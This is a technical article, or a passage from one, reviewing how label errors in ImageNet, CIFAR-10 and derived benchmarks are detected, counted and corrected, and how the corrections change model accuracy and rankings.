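For QuickDraw, the workers checked only a random sample of 2,500 flagged doodles. They confirmed label errors in 74.8% of them, which extrapolates to about 5.1 million errors among all the flagged doodles.

Between 15% and 75% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the benchmark. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, most of the flagged labels were correct, so deleting every flagged picture would have removed more correct labels than wrong ones.

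"Error" is also a broad term here. Of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, 1,428 were pictures for which a majority of workers preferred the classifier's class. In 597 cases the majority saw both the given class and the classifier's, in 293 it saw neither, and in 598 there was no majority. On CIFAR-10, only 18 of the 54 errors had a clear replacement label. For 32 others the workers disagreed, probably often because the pictures are so small. Northcutt and colleagues used the corrected labels to rescore published models, and found that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabeled pictures were more common.

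### From 6% to 20%

The audit's error rates are lower bounds because people checked only the pictures that confident learning had flagged. To estimate how many errors it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues themselves reviewed one random unflagged ImageNet picture from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged picture from each of the 934 classes that had any.

The reviewers, whom the paper calls experts, were the three authors and an experienced labeler. Their advantage over the crowd workers was mostly time and care rather than expertise, since they spent 67 seconds on each picture and looked up classes they did not know. At least two of them judged every picture without knowing whether it had been flagged, and they settled their 438 disagreements by discussion.

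| Sample | Recorded label right | Other class right | Both classes present | Neither class present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (934 pictures) | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Unflagged (1,000 pictures) | 84.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

By the audit's definition, 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones were wrong, so a flagged label was about 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. Because 89% of ImageNet's validation pictures had no flag, the wrong labels among them amount to about 14% of the whole set. Adding the 6% that the crowd workers had confirmed as wrong gives an estimated error rate of 20%.

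If this estimate is right, confident learning had found about 2,900 of 10,000 errors, a recall of 29%, compared with 78% to 96% on the altered CIFAR-10 labels. Recall is also low for plain mistakes, where the other class was the right one. The expert percentages imply about 960 of these among the flagged pictures and 1,430 among the unflagged ones, so the method found about 40% of them. The 40% is rough because the 1,430 is based on only 32 pictures.

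The 20% is also well above ReImageNet's 12%, mainly because the audit counted a label as an error when the picture showed both the recorded class and a rival one, and ReImageNet did not. Such labels make up more than half of the errors in the unflagged sample (9.1 of 16 percentage points).

Without the multi-label images, the audit's error rate is close to ReImageNet's 12%. The rate among unflagged images is then 6.9%, or about 3,070 images in the whole set, and the crowd workers' count of wrong labels among flagged images drops from 2,916 to 2,319. Together these make about 5,400 wrong labels, or 10.8%. Using the experts' stricter judgments on flagged images instead of the crowd's gives about 9%. Both figures are slightly below 12%, which makes sense because the reviewers compared only two classes and could easily accept a plausible recorded label when the right answer was a third class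 they weren't shown.

### Where confident learning goes wrong

Confident learning wrongly flags a correct label when the classifier gives too high a probability to another class. This happens mostly with unusual pictures. One flagged picture was a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine, and another showed a runway from an airplane's pilot seat, with only a bit of the nose in view. A classifier trained mostly on whole sewing machines and on airplanes seen from outside has little basis for recognizing either. These are often the pictures a benchmark most needs, because they test whether a model has learned more than the typical view.

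Human review removes most false alarms but adds some mistakes. One ImageNet picture labeled "tick" shows a camel spider. The classifier proposed "scorpion", and the crowd workers accepted that label, which is also wrong. When workers see only two classes, they tend to choose the better one. On the pictures that both groups reviewed, the workers accepted the classifier's class more often than the experts did, and the experts more often answered "neither".

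The method misses a wrong label when the classifier gives too little probability to the true class. This happens consistently when the classifier has learned the same mistake. Cross-validation keeps the classifier from memorizing a single wrong label, because the picture is not in the training data, but it does not help with an error that occurs hundreds of times. For example, a network trained on ImageNet learns to call some tigers "tiger cat", and its predictions then match the same mistake in the validation set.

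Real label errors often arise when people or search engines confuse things that look alike, which classifiers also find hard to separate, whereas altered labels do not depend on anything in the picture beyond its class. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 29% recall on ImageNet and about 90% on altered CIFAR-10 labels.

The choice of classifier also affects which labels are flagged. Northcutt and colleagues tried several common networks on each dataset and kept the most accurate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not match well with the pictures on which human labelers disagreed.

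### Watching the network while it trains

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also uses a classifier's behavior during training to find wrong labels. Suppose a picture of a bird is labeled "dog". Training on this picture shifts the network's parameters toward the answer "dog", while training on the correctly labeled birds shifts them toward "bird". The network usually starts to predict "dog" for this bird only late in training, when it memorizes the picture.

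The method measures this conflict using logits, the network's raw scores for each class before they become probabilities. In every pass through the training data, it subtracts the highest logit among the other classes from the logit of the recorded class. The average of these margins over all passes is the area under the margin. It is clearly positive for a typical dog labeled "dog" and strongly negative for the mislabeled bird. The method averages over passes because the margin in a single pass varies too much to separate good labels from bad ones.

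Pleiss and colleagues set the cutoff score by adding a fake class. In a dataset with ten classes, they relabeled one in eleven training pictures as belonging to an eleventh. The network can learn these labels only by memorizing them, so the pictures behave like mislabeled data. The method then flags any remaining picture whose score is at or below the 99th percentile of the fake class's scores. A second run relabels different pictures so that it can check those relabeled in the first. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, before the network has memorized much, so together they take about as much computation as training one network.

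When labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet were flipped at random, precision and recall were both at least 90% at high noise rates. Results were weaker at low noise rates, especially with many classes. Recall also fell when the errors were systematic. For example, if 40% of all birds are labeled "dog", the network learns to give every bird a substantial "dog" score, so a mislabeled bird no longer stands out as much as a picture from the fake class.

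On the original training sets, the method flagged 3.0% of CIFAR-10, 13.0% of CIFAR-100 and 2.7% of ImageNet. Pleiss and colleagues found the low ImageNet figure unsurprising because people had annotated the dataset carefully. Given ReImageNet's results, the figure seems more likely to reflect low recall, unless the training labels are far more accurate than the validation labels.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many such detectors under the same rules, including confident learning and the area under the margin. The datasets included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial errors, and photographs of clothing and food with real errors. Each detector had to flag exactly as many pictures as there were wrong labels, and its score was the share of wrong labels it missed. This makes precision and recall equal, so a detector can't score well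 by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. The method requires knowing the noise rate, which users of a real dataset rarely know.

No detector was best in every setting. The most reliable one averages the network's probabilities over all training passes and computes a margin from the averages, whereas the area under the margin averages the margins themselves. Pickler and colleagues also found that out-of-sample predictions did not consistently help. Most methods other than confident learning did better with predictions recorded during a single training run on all the data. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual labels, so early predictions already help show which labels don't fit.

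### Many classifiers and vision-language judges

Flagging a picture only when many classifiers all reject its label reduces the dependence on any single one. Guo tested this on ImageNet's validation set with ReImageNet as the reference. The study was about benchmark builders who keep only the pictures that strong models get wrong, hoping that these are the hard ones. This filter also collects wrong labels, so it works as an error detector.

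Vision-language models take both images and text, so one can ask them directly whether a label fits. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The table compares the judges with the classifiers. The recall figures for the classifiers are approximate and derived from Guo's error rates.

| Flag a picture if | Pictures flagged | Precision | Recall |
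|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 misses the recorded label | 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| four models all miss it | 10.8% | 41% | about 40% |
| 66 classifiers all miss it | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |
| both vision-language judges reject it | 7.5% | 68% | 47% |

As usual, a stricter rule gives more reliable flags but finds fewer of the errors. Even when 66 classifiers all miss the recorded label, that label is right in about four cases out of ten. Guo also ranked the pictures by the classifiers' average probability for the recorded label. When this ranking was used to flag as many pictures as the strictest rule, it had a precision of 58% and mostly picked the same pictures, so a complicated vote offers little advantage over a simple average.

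The two judges were better than the vote of four models on both measures while flagging fewer pictures. But the comparison used a random sample of only 292 pictures, of which 32 had a wrong label. The judges flagged 22 pictures, 15 of them correctly, and missed 17 errors, so a few different answers would change both percentages noticeably.

Guo also scored ReaL, the human relabeling by Beyer and colleagues, as a detector on the same 292 pictures. It had a precision of 36% and a recall of 56%, so the judges raised fewer false alarms than a complete human relabeling but found somewhat fewer errors. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in ReImageNet.

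The judges did better when other models had already picked out suspicious pictures. On 486 pictures that classifiers had repeatedly failed on, half of the labels were wrong, and the judges reached 86% precision and 68% recall. Much of the gain in precision comes from the higher share of errors, which leaves fewer correct labels to flag by mistake.

The judges did worst on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs selected because an older network misclassified them. One person reviewed 200 of these pictures without seeing any model's answers and could decide on 140, of which 14 had a wrong label. The judges found one of the 14. Guo had checked the judges on ImageNet pictures beforehand, but that check did not reveal this weakness. Anyone using such judges on a new dataset therefore needs a human-checked sample from that dataset.

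Vision-language models can also detect label errors by measuring how far a picture lies from the text of its label, because they represent pictures and texts as points in one shared space. *LEMoN* (2024) describes a method that also uses the nearest neighbors of both the picture and the label, giving less weight to neighbors that are far away or probably mislabeled.

Finding label errors is harder still in object detection, because the method must also find objects that nobody labeled. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods against their own relabeling, counting only clear errors on objects at least 40 pixels tall. On COCO, a baseline that used the detection model's scores had a precision of 27% and a recall of 45%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the same baseline had a precision of 21% and a recall of 47%, and none of the specialized methods balanced the two better.

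### Estimating the noise rate by sampling

Finding wrong labels and estimating how many there are need different methods. A detector with low recall can save reviewers a lot of time, but counting only its confirmed flags understates the noise rate, as the 6% estimate for ImageNet did. A random sample avoids this bias, and a random sample of unflagged images revealed the errors the audit had missed.

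*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the noise rate with as few expert checks as possible. After each check, the method updates its prediction of how often an expert would change the labels in each class. It is then more likely to draw the next picture from large classes where the outcome is uncertain, and it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The resulting range for the noise rate is valid whenever the auditor stops, even if the predictions were poor.

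Lin and colleagues simulated such audits on datasets that people had already relabeled. To estimate the noise rate within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, their method needed a median of 1,394 checks on ImageNet's validation set, with ReImageNet's labels standing in for the expert's. Uniform random sampling with the same statistics needed 1,539. On a version of CIFAR-10 with crowd workers' labels, their method needed 790 checks and random sampling needed 980.

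The savings on ImageNet are modest, perhaps because 1,400 checks spread over 1,000 classes give little information about any one class. Still, both numbers of checks are small next to the 50,000 validation images, and lower than the 1,934 pictures in the 2021 expert review. The guarantee covers only random sampling error. If the experts can't tell two breeds of terrier apart, the stated range will not include the resulting error in the estimate.

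## Scoring models again on corrected test labels

Once people have corrected a test set's labels, researchers can score a trained model's existing predictions against them without retraining the model. The difference between the model's original accuracy, measured against the published labels, and its corrected accuracy, measured against the corrected ones, is how much the errors lowered or raised its score. Scoring many models this way also shows whether the errors ranked them in the wrong order.

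Correcting ImageNet's test labels changes the overall ranking of models only slightly. The best models stay on top, and only models with similar scores switch ranks. When models are scored only on the mislabeled images, the ranking nearly reverses. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that small networks may be the better choice where wrong labels are common, but their data support this less well than their summary suggests.

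### The 2021 rankings

Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 pre-trained networks from the Keras and PyTorch libraries. They changed the labels of 1,428 ImageNet pictures to the classifier's predicted class, which most crowd workers in their audit had preferred. They dropped the other 1,488 confirmed errors because these had no clear replacement label. This left 48,512 pictures, 2.9% of them with a new label.

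The 34 models ranked almost exactly as before because the relabeled pictures were too few to change the order much. On these 1,428 pictures, 2.9% of the test set, the models' corrected accuracy ranged from 59% to 82%. That 23-point gap shifts one model's total accuracy against another's by at most 0.7 points, while total accuracies ranged from 54.5% to 80.8%.

The researchers then scored the models on only the 1,428 relabeled pictures, once against the wrong labels and once against the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from 34th to 1st. The table shows how often some of the models gave the wrong label and how often they gave the corrected one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

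| Model | Rank with wrong labels | Rank with corrected labels | Gave the wrong label | Gave the corrected label | Gave another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 34 | 1 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 20 | 2 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 21 | 5 | 13.2% | 72.6% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 9 | 28 | 14.9% | 66.8% | 18.3% |
| NASNet (Keras) | 1 | 29 | 19.6% | 66.3% | 14.1% |
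| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 31 | 34 | 11.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% |

Northcutt and colleagues offered two explanations, neither of which they tested. Small networks may be less able to learn the patterns in the wrong labels, or researchers may have spent years choosing large designs by their scores on these same labels, errors included. Northcutt and colleagues also suggested that large networks may react more strongly when the test labels no longer follow the same pattern as the training labels.

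The same tendency appeared on CIFAR-10, but only 18 of its pictures had a corrected label. VGG-11 predicted the corrected label for 12 of them and the larger VGG-19 for 7, so the result rests on a difference of five pictures.

### What the 9% claim means

The paper's best-known claim is that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of mislabeled pictures rises by 6 percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%. Northcutt and colleagues calculated what would happen if they removed correctly labeled pictures from the test set at random and kept all the mislabeled ones, with their corrected labels.

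Let C be the number of mislabeled pictures and B the number of correctly labeled ones. A model has accuracy a_C on the mislabeled pictures, scored with corrected labels, and a_B on the others. After the removal of a fraction x of the correctly labeled pictures, (1 − x)B of them remain, and the model's expected accuracy is

A = [a_C · C + a_B · (1 − x)B] / [C + (1 − x)B].

The mislabeled share of the remaining pictures is N = C / [C + (1 − x)B]. Substituting N gives a simpler form:

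A = N · a_C + (1 − N) · a_B.

The accuracy is therefore a weighted average in which the mislabeled pictures count for more as their share, N, grows. Suppose a large network leads a small one by g_B points on the correctly labeled pictures, and the small one leads by g_C points on the mislabeled ones. They tie when N · g_C = (1 − N) · g_B, or N = g_B / (g_B + g_C).

Checking the claim requires each model's accuracy on the correctly labeled pictures. *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (Northcutt, 2019) lists the original accuracy of all 34 networks on the full validation set, and subtracting the pictures with confirmed errors gives an estimate. This assumes that each model matched the recorded label as often on the 1,488 dropped pictures as on the 1,428 relabeled ones.

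| Model | Correctly labeled pictures | Mislabeled pictures, corrected labels | Total at N = 2.9% | Total at N = 9.2% | Total at N = 43.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 82.4% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 73.8% | 66.8% | 73.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 78.9% | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| NASNet | 84.6% | 66.3% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% |

The 9% figure holds for the Keras version of ResNet-50. That version is 1.6 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on correctly labeled pictures and 15.6 points less accurate on mislabeled ones, so the two tie when 1.6 / (1.6 + 15.6), or about 9%, of the pictures are mislabeled. The PyTorch version is nearly five points more accurate than the Keras one on the full validation set (75.1% against 70.4%). It is 6.7 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on correctly labeled pictures and stays ahead until about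 43% of the pictures are mislabeled. NASNet stays ahead of ResNet-18 until about 44%. Northcutt had noted in 2019 that ResNets do better in PyTorch and that the published accuracies of Keras models were usually too high.

A rise from 2.9% to 9% is also larger than it sounds, because it requires throwing out about 70% of the correctly labeled pictures. Reaching 43% requires throwing out about 96%. For CIFAR-10, the claim is that VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 once the mislabeled share has risen by 5 points, but a rise of that size would leave only about 350 of the 10,000 test pictures.

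The calculation also gives little evidence about training on noisier data, because all the models learned from ImageNet's training labels. A company with a noisier dataset would usually have noisier training labels too, and it would have to train the networks on those labels to find out which does best.

Northcutt and colleagues argued that their analysis understates the problem, because the audit missed many errors and the true mislabeled share is higher than 2.9%. ReImageNet confirms that the share is higher, finding that for 8.3% of the pictures the recorded class is wrong and another ImageNet class is right. That share alone is not enough to tell whether ImageNet is close to the 9% tipping point, because the formula also needs the models' accuracy on the errors that the audit missed, which may be very different from their accuracy on those it found.

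### How the choice of pictures favors some models

A model gives one first guess per picture, so the more often it gives the wrong label, the fewer chances it has to give the corrected one. NASNet gave the corrected label 16.1 points less often than ResNet-18. NASNet giving the wrong label more often accounts for 13.1 of those points, and its giving some third class more often accounts for the other 3. The limit of one guess makes a negative relationship between the two rankings likely from the start, but it doesn't make the result false, since a model that reproduces a wrong label has made a mistake.

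The constraint no longer applies when each model gets five guesses, because these can include both the original and the corrected label. Northcutt and colleagues found that the negative relationship also disappeared. They suggested that the models had overfitted to top-1 accuracy in particular, but the extra guesses alone could explain much of the change.

How the pictures were selected is a bigger problem. A ResNet-50 flagged pictures whose recorded labels disagreed with its predictions, and its most probable class became the proposed correction. The set of 1,428 contains only pictures for which crowd workers accepted that correction. The flagging network would therefore score 0% with the wrong labels and 100% with the corrected ones. Models that make predictions similar to this network's have an advantage, and a better model gets no credit for errors that the flagging network missed.

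Neither of the two ResNet-50s in the ranking scores near 100%, so the flagging predictions must have come from a different version of the network, perhaps one with extra training on the validation pictures. This makes it hard to say which models benefited, though the scores give some hints. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 leads the next-best model by almost nine points and ResNet-34, its closest relative, by ten. Accuracy drops by only two points from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152, which has more than four times as many layers. If ResNet-18 led because it is small, one would expect a smoother decline. AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets, the three least accurate networks overall, also have the three lowest scores on the corrected labels.

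The twelve best models on the corrected labels are all PyTorch versions. This is weak evidence that the network used to flag possible label errors came from PyTorch, because PyTorch versions tend to be more accurate in general.

Some of the corrections may also be wrong. Of the 934 flagged pictures that both groups reviewed, crowd workers preferred the network's class for 205, while the more careful expert reviewers preferred it for 165. If the same proportion held for all 1,428 corrections, the experts would have accepted about 280 fewer. NASNet gave the recorded label for about 190 more pictures than ResNet-18 did, and the recorded label may have been right for some of them.

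The way the mislabeled images were selected could therefore explain most of ResNet-18's unusual lead, and the published scores cannot rule this out. No separate critique of the experiment seems to have appeared. A test without this selection effect needs mislabeled images that no single classifier selected, and the ReImageNet labels come closer to meeting that requirement.

### Accuracy on the ReImageNet labels

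Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on their new labels for the validation set. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid class in the picture, accepted either name for duplicate classes, and left out the 1,886 pictures that show no ImageNet class. The last column of the table covers the 2,763 pictures whose only valid class differs from the recorded one.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet labels | Gain (points) | Mislabeled pictures, new label |
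|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.1 | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 | 36.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | image-text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 42.6% |
| DINOv3 | supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 | 35.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | image-text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 2.6 | 43.0% |
| SigLIP | image-text | 84.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 | 43.7% |
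| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 | 45.9% |

Supervised models learn ImageNet's classes from its training labels. Image-text models such as SigLIP learn from captioned pictures on the web, then choose the class name that best fits a picture. Multimodal language models answer in words when asked about a picture, and software then has to match the answer to a class.

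The multimodal language models gain 5 to 6 points and the supervised models at most 1.2. Part of the reason is that supervised models have learned which object ImageNet's labels usually name when a picture shows several. For example, a supervised model may have learned that pictures of a desk with a computer mouse on it are usually labeled "computer mouse", whereas a language model has no basis for choosing the mouse over the desk. The new scoring accepts either answer. But even with the new labels, GPT-5.4 is almost 14 points behind EVA-02, so wrong labels account for only part of the gap.

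On the corrected labels, the top two and bottom three of the ten models keep their places. EfficientNetV2 drops from 3rd to 5th and DINOv3 from 5th to 7th, while the three image-text models each move up one or two places. Kendall's tau measures such changes as the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Here 4 of the 45 pairs switch, so tau is 0.82. In all four, an image-text model overtakes EfficientNetV2 or DINOv3. The models that switch were all within 2.2 points of one another on the original labels.

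The last column confirms part of the 2021 finding on pictures that no single classifier selected. The supervised models, which lead on the whole set, do worst on the mislabeled pictures. The column gives little support to the idea that smaller networks do better on these pictures, since the four supervised models score within 1.2 points of one another. EVA-02 leads EfficientNetV2 by 3.1 points on correctly labeled pictures with a single valid class and trails it by 1.2 on the mislabeled ones. By the formula above, the two would tie only if about 73% of the pictures were mislabeled. GPT-5.4 would catch up with EVA-02 at about 60%. In ReImageNet, 8.8% of the pictures with one valid class are mislabeled.

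All ten models are also much less accurate on these mislabeled pictures than the 34 older networks were on theirs (36% to 46%, compared with 59% to 82%), although most of the ten are far better classifiers. The 2021 scores were high largely because the pictures were ones whose corrected labels a ResNet-50 had already predicted.

ReImageNet also has a selection effect, though a milder one. Its annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, an image-text model, which may help related models such as SigLIP. Guo measured a similar effect in a different set of corrections, for which three classifiers had proposed candidate classes. Corrected labels raised the accuracy of those three by 9.6 points on average and that of other top models by 8.7. If the bias in ReImageNet is also about 0.9 points, it could explain some of SigLIP's rise in the ranking, but not the 7-point gap on mislabeled pictures.

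Accepting any valid class also makes the test easier, so scores on ReImageNet labels aren't directly comparable with a decade of published scores. Volkov and colleagues therefore built a stricter version from 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labeled object. On these crops, the giant SigLIP 2 came first with 78.9%, and EVA-02, the leader on whole images, fell to third with 77.8%. Cropping, rather than the labels, caused some of this change by removing the surroundings that supervised models rely on.

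### An earlier partial relabeling

Much of the same team had already run a smaller version of this experiment. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabeled the 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, which exclude most wild animals, and scored 13 models on the new labels. Score changes ranged from a gain of 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2, the weakest model, to a loss of 0.1 for EVA-02. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points.

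The rankings changed in much the same way as they later did on the full set. EfficientNetV2 fell from 3rd to 5th, and the smaller SigLIP 2 model rose from 6th to 4th. On images whose only valid class differed from the recorded label, the order nearly reversed. InternVL3.5, a multimodal language model that ranked 11th overall, came first, and EVA-02 came 12th.

Kisel and colleagues also counted how many pictures each model got right under both sets of labels, which explains why EVA-02's score hardly moves. It got 90.1% of the pictures right under the old labels and 90.0% under the new ones, but only 84.4% were right under both. It lost 5.8 points on pictures where it had given a label that the annotators rejected, and gained almost as many on others. The lost points correspond to about 1,800 of the 2,972 pictures whose labels the annotators replaced, so EVA-02 gave the rejected label for about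 61% of these pictures. GPT-4o did so for about 38%. EVA-02 could hardly have matched so many wrong labels unless it had learned the same errors from the training set.

However, some of these rejected labels were probably right. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' new labels on some of the 2,972 pictures, and when the annotators looked at those pictures again, they often changed their labels.

The scoring counted pictures without a valid class, 4.3% of the set, as correct for every model. This helps weak models most, because strong ones had already matched many of the recorded labels. Volkov and colleagues later left these pictures out and found the same changes in rank, so the scoring rule did not cause those changes.

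The way a language model is prompted can affect its score as much as the labels do. Kisel and colleagues either gave each model the list of 1,000 class names or let it describe the picture freely and then matched the description to the closest class name. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the list and 70.9% without it, a difference of 5.5 points, which is almost as large as the 6 points it gained from the new labels. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, ranged from 43.4% to 62.0% depending on the method, partly because it often gave an answer that wasn't on the list. How language models compare with supervised classifiers therefore depends on both the labels and the prompt.

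### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets around ImageNet's classes, often to check how well models classify unusual pictures. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new pictures. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions. CounterAnimal shows animals against different backgrounds. These sets have new pictures, but they keep ImageNet's badly defined classes.

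Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of errors in each set without relabeling it, using the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and the giant SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer conflicted with the ReImageNet labels for at most about 5% of these pictures, which they took as the rate at which both models are wrong together. On the derived sets, the shared answer conflicted with the set's own labels more often, and they attributed the excess to wrong labels. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the models agreed on 6,801 pictures and conflicted with the label on 11.15% of them, against an expected 4.74%. The excess is 6.4 percentage points, or 436 errors.

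| Test set | Pictures | Conflict with the set's labels | Expected from ImageNet | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 | 2.3% |
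| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 293 | 2.2% |

The estimate is a true minimum only if the two models are wrong together no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose pictures that confuse classifiers. Human checks still suggest that the estimates are low. A relabeling of ImageNet-V2 by Esla Anzaku and colleagues, which Guo used, found that 11.9% of the labels were wrong, and Guo's human check of ImageNet-A found about 10%.

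Volkov and colleagues also concluded that the derived sets amplify ImageNet's errors, because conflict rates on those sets are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as on ImageNet. But the ImageNet rates come from corrected labels and the derived sets' rates from uncorrected ones, so the comparison shows that the derived sets contain errors, but not that they contain more than ImageNet's original labels do.

### Benchmarks built from pictures that models get wrong

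When models score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong, as they did for ImageNet-A. This method selects mislabeled pictures as well as hard ones.

In Guo's main experiment, all 66 supervised classifiers failed to predict the recorded label on 1,892 of ImageNet's validation images. Among the 1,833 of these that ReImageNet's annotators were sure about, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set.

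The share of wrong labels after filtering is θ = πc / f, where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, f is the share of all pictures that pass the filter, and c is the share of mislabeled pictures that pass. With all 66 classifiers, f is about 3.75% and c is about 20.7%, so θ = 11.1% × 20.7 / 3.75, or roughly 61%. Only about 1.6% of correctly labeled pictures pass, so a mislabeled picture is more than 12 times as likely to pass as a correctly labeled one.

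Another 26% of the pictures that passed had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so the models may have named a different one. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object whose class none of the 66 models could name, which is the kind of picture a benchmark builder wants.

Each time Guo tightened the filter to halve the share of pictures that passed, the share of wrong labels among those pictures grew by a factor of about 1.4. Guo then applied the published rules of three benchmarks to the ImageNet validation pictures. The ImageNet-D rule selects pictures that four models all get wrong, and 41% of the pictures it selected had wrong labels. The ImageNet-Hard rule selects pictures that the image-text model CLIP gets wrong on 324 different crops, and 54% of the pictures it selected had wrong labels.

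The ImageNet-A rule gave only 24%, although it kept fewer pictures than either of the others. It limits models to 200 classes, which removes many confusions for correctly and wrongly labeled pictures alike. The real ImageNet-A has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself. Its builders also had people select clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors.

ImageNet-Hard itself has 10,980 pictures, about half of them from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched these to their originals and found that for 32% of them, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. This is well below the 54% from the simulated rule, partly because ImageNet-Hard's builders had removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels.

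The effect of the corrections on accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Guo scored 103 models on the matched pictures under two rules. Lenient scoring accepts both the original answers and the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found. Under this rule, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the annotators' classes and leaves out pictures that have none. Under this rule, the same model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the uncertainty range for this gain includes zero. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for the 13% of its former successes that had matched classes not in the picture. Most of the 8-point gain under lenient scoring therefore comes from accepting more answers.

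The rankings changed little in either case. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95 under lenient scoring and 0.93 under strict scoring. Under strict scoring, no top-ten model moved by more than two places. Tau was 0.90 on a sample from the whole benchmark, where two vision-language models supplied some of the corrections. These values are higher than the 0.82 for the ten models on ReImageNet, probably in part because Guo's 103 models include many weak ones that no correction could bring close to the best.

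CLIP is hurt most by how ImageNet-Hard was built, because the benchmark includes only images that CLIP got wrong. It ranked last of the 103 models, and correcting the labels raised it only to 101st under lenient scoring.

Correcting labels can change what a benchmark seems to show about a family of models even when the ranking stays stable. Researchers often ask whether a model does better on a hard benchmark than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, 22 image-text models like CLIP scored an average of 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. This reversal depends on the half of the benchmark that vision-language models corrected, using candidate classes that came partly from an image-text model. On the half that people relabeled, the average stayed below the prediction, rising from 12.5 points below to 8.4 points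 below.

Guo also tried to build a hard test without the errors. Of the 5,735 validation pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, Guo kept the 444 that show only their labeled class according to both ReImageNet and the earlier relabeling by Beyer and colleagues. On the unchecked pictures, 36 models not used in the filtering averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on pictures with wrong labels. The same models averaged 44% on the verified pictures and 79% on the whole validation set, so the verified pictures are hard even though their labels are correct. The ranking of the 36 models changed more than on ImageNet-Hard, with a tau of 0.85 and shifts of up to eight places, though chance has more effect on a test of 444 pictures.

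## Random label flipping: the procedure and its mathematics

Correcting a test set shows how much its label errors distort the scores, but only at the benchmark's existing noise rate. To measure the effect of a higher rate, researchers add more errors, usually by random label flipping.

If random flipping makes every wrong class equally likely, a simple formula converts a model's accuracy on the original labels into its expected accuracy on the flipped ones. With ten classes, the more accurate of two models should still score higher as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. The formula applies only to labels that the model did not train on, and it does not hold for errors that follow a pattern, as most errors in real benchmarks do.

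### The procedure

An experimenter starts with a benchmark whose labels are mostly right and chooses a noise rate η, for example 40%. A program picks 40% of the training pictures at random and changes each one's label to another class. It does this once, before training, so a frog mislabeled "truck" keeps that label throughout. If the program picked a new 40% to mislabel in every pass through the data, the frog would have its correct label in most passes, and the errors would largely average out.

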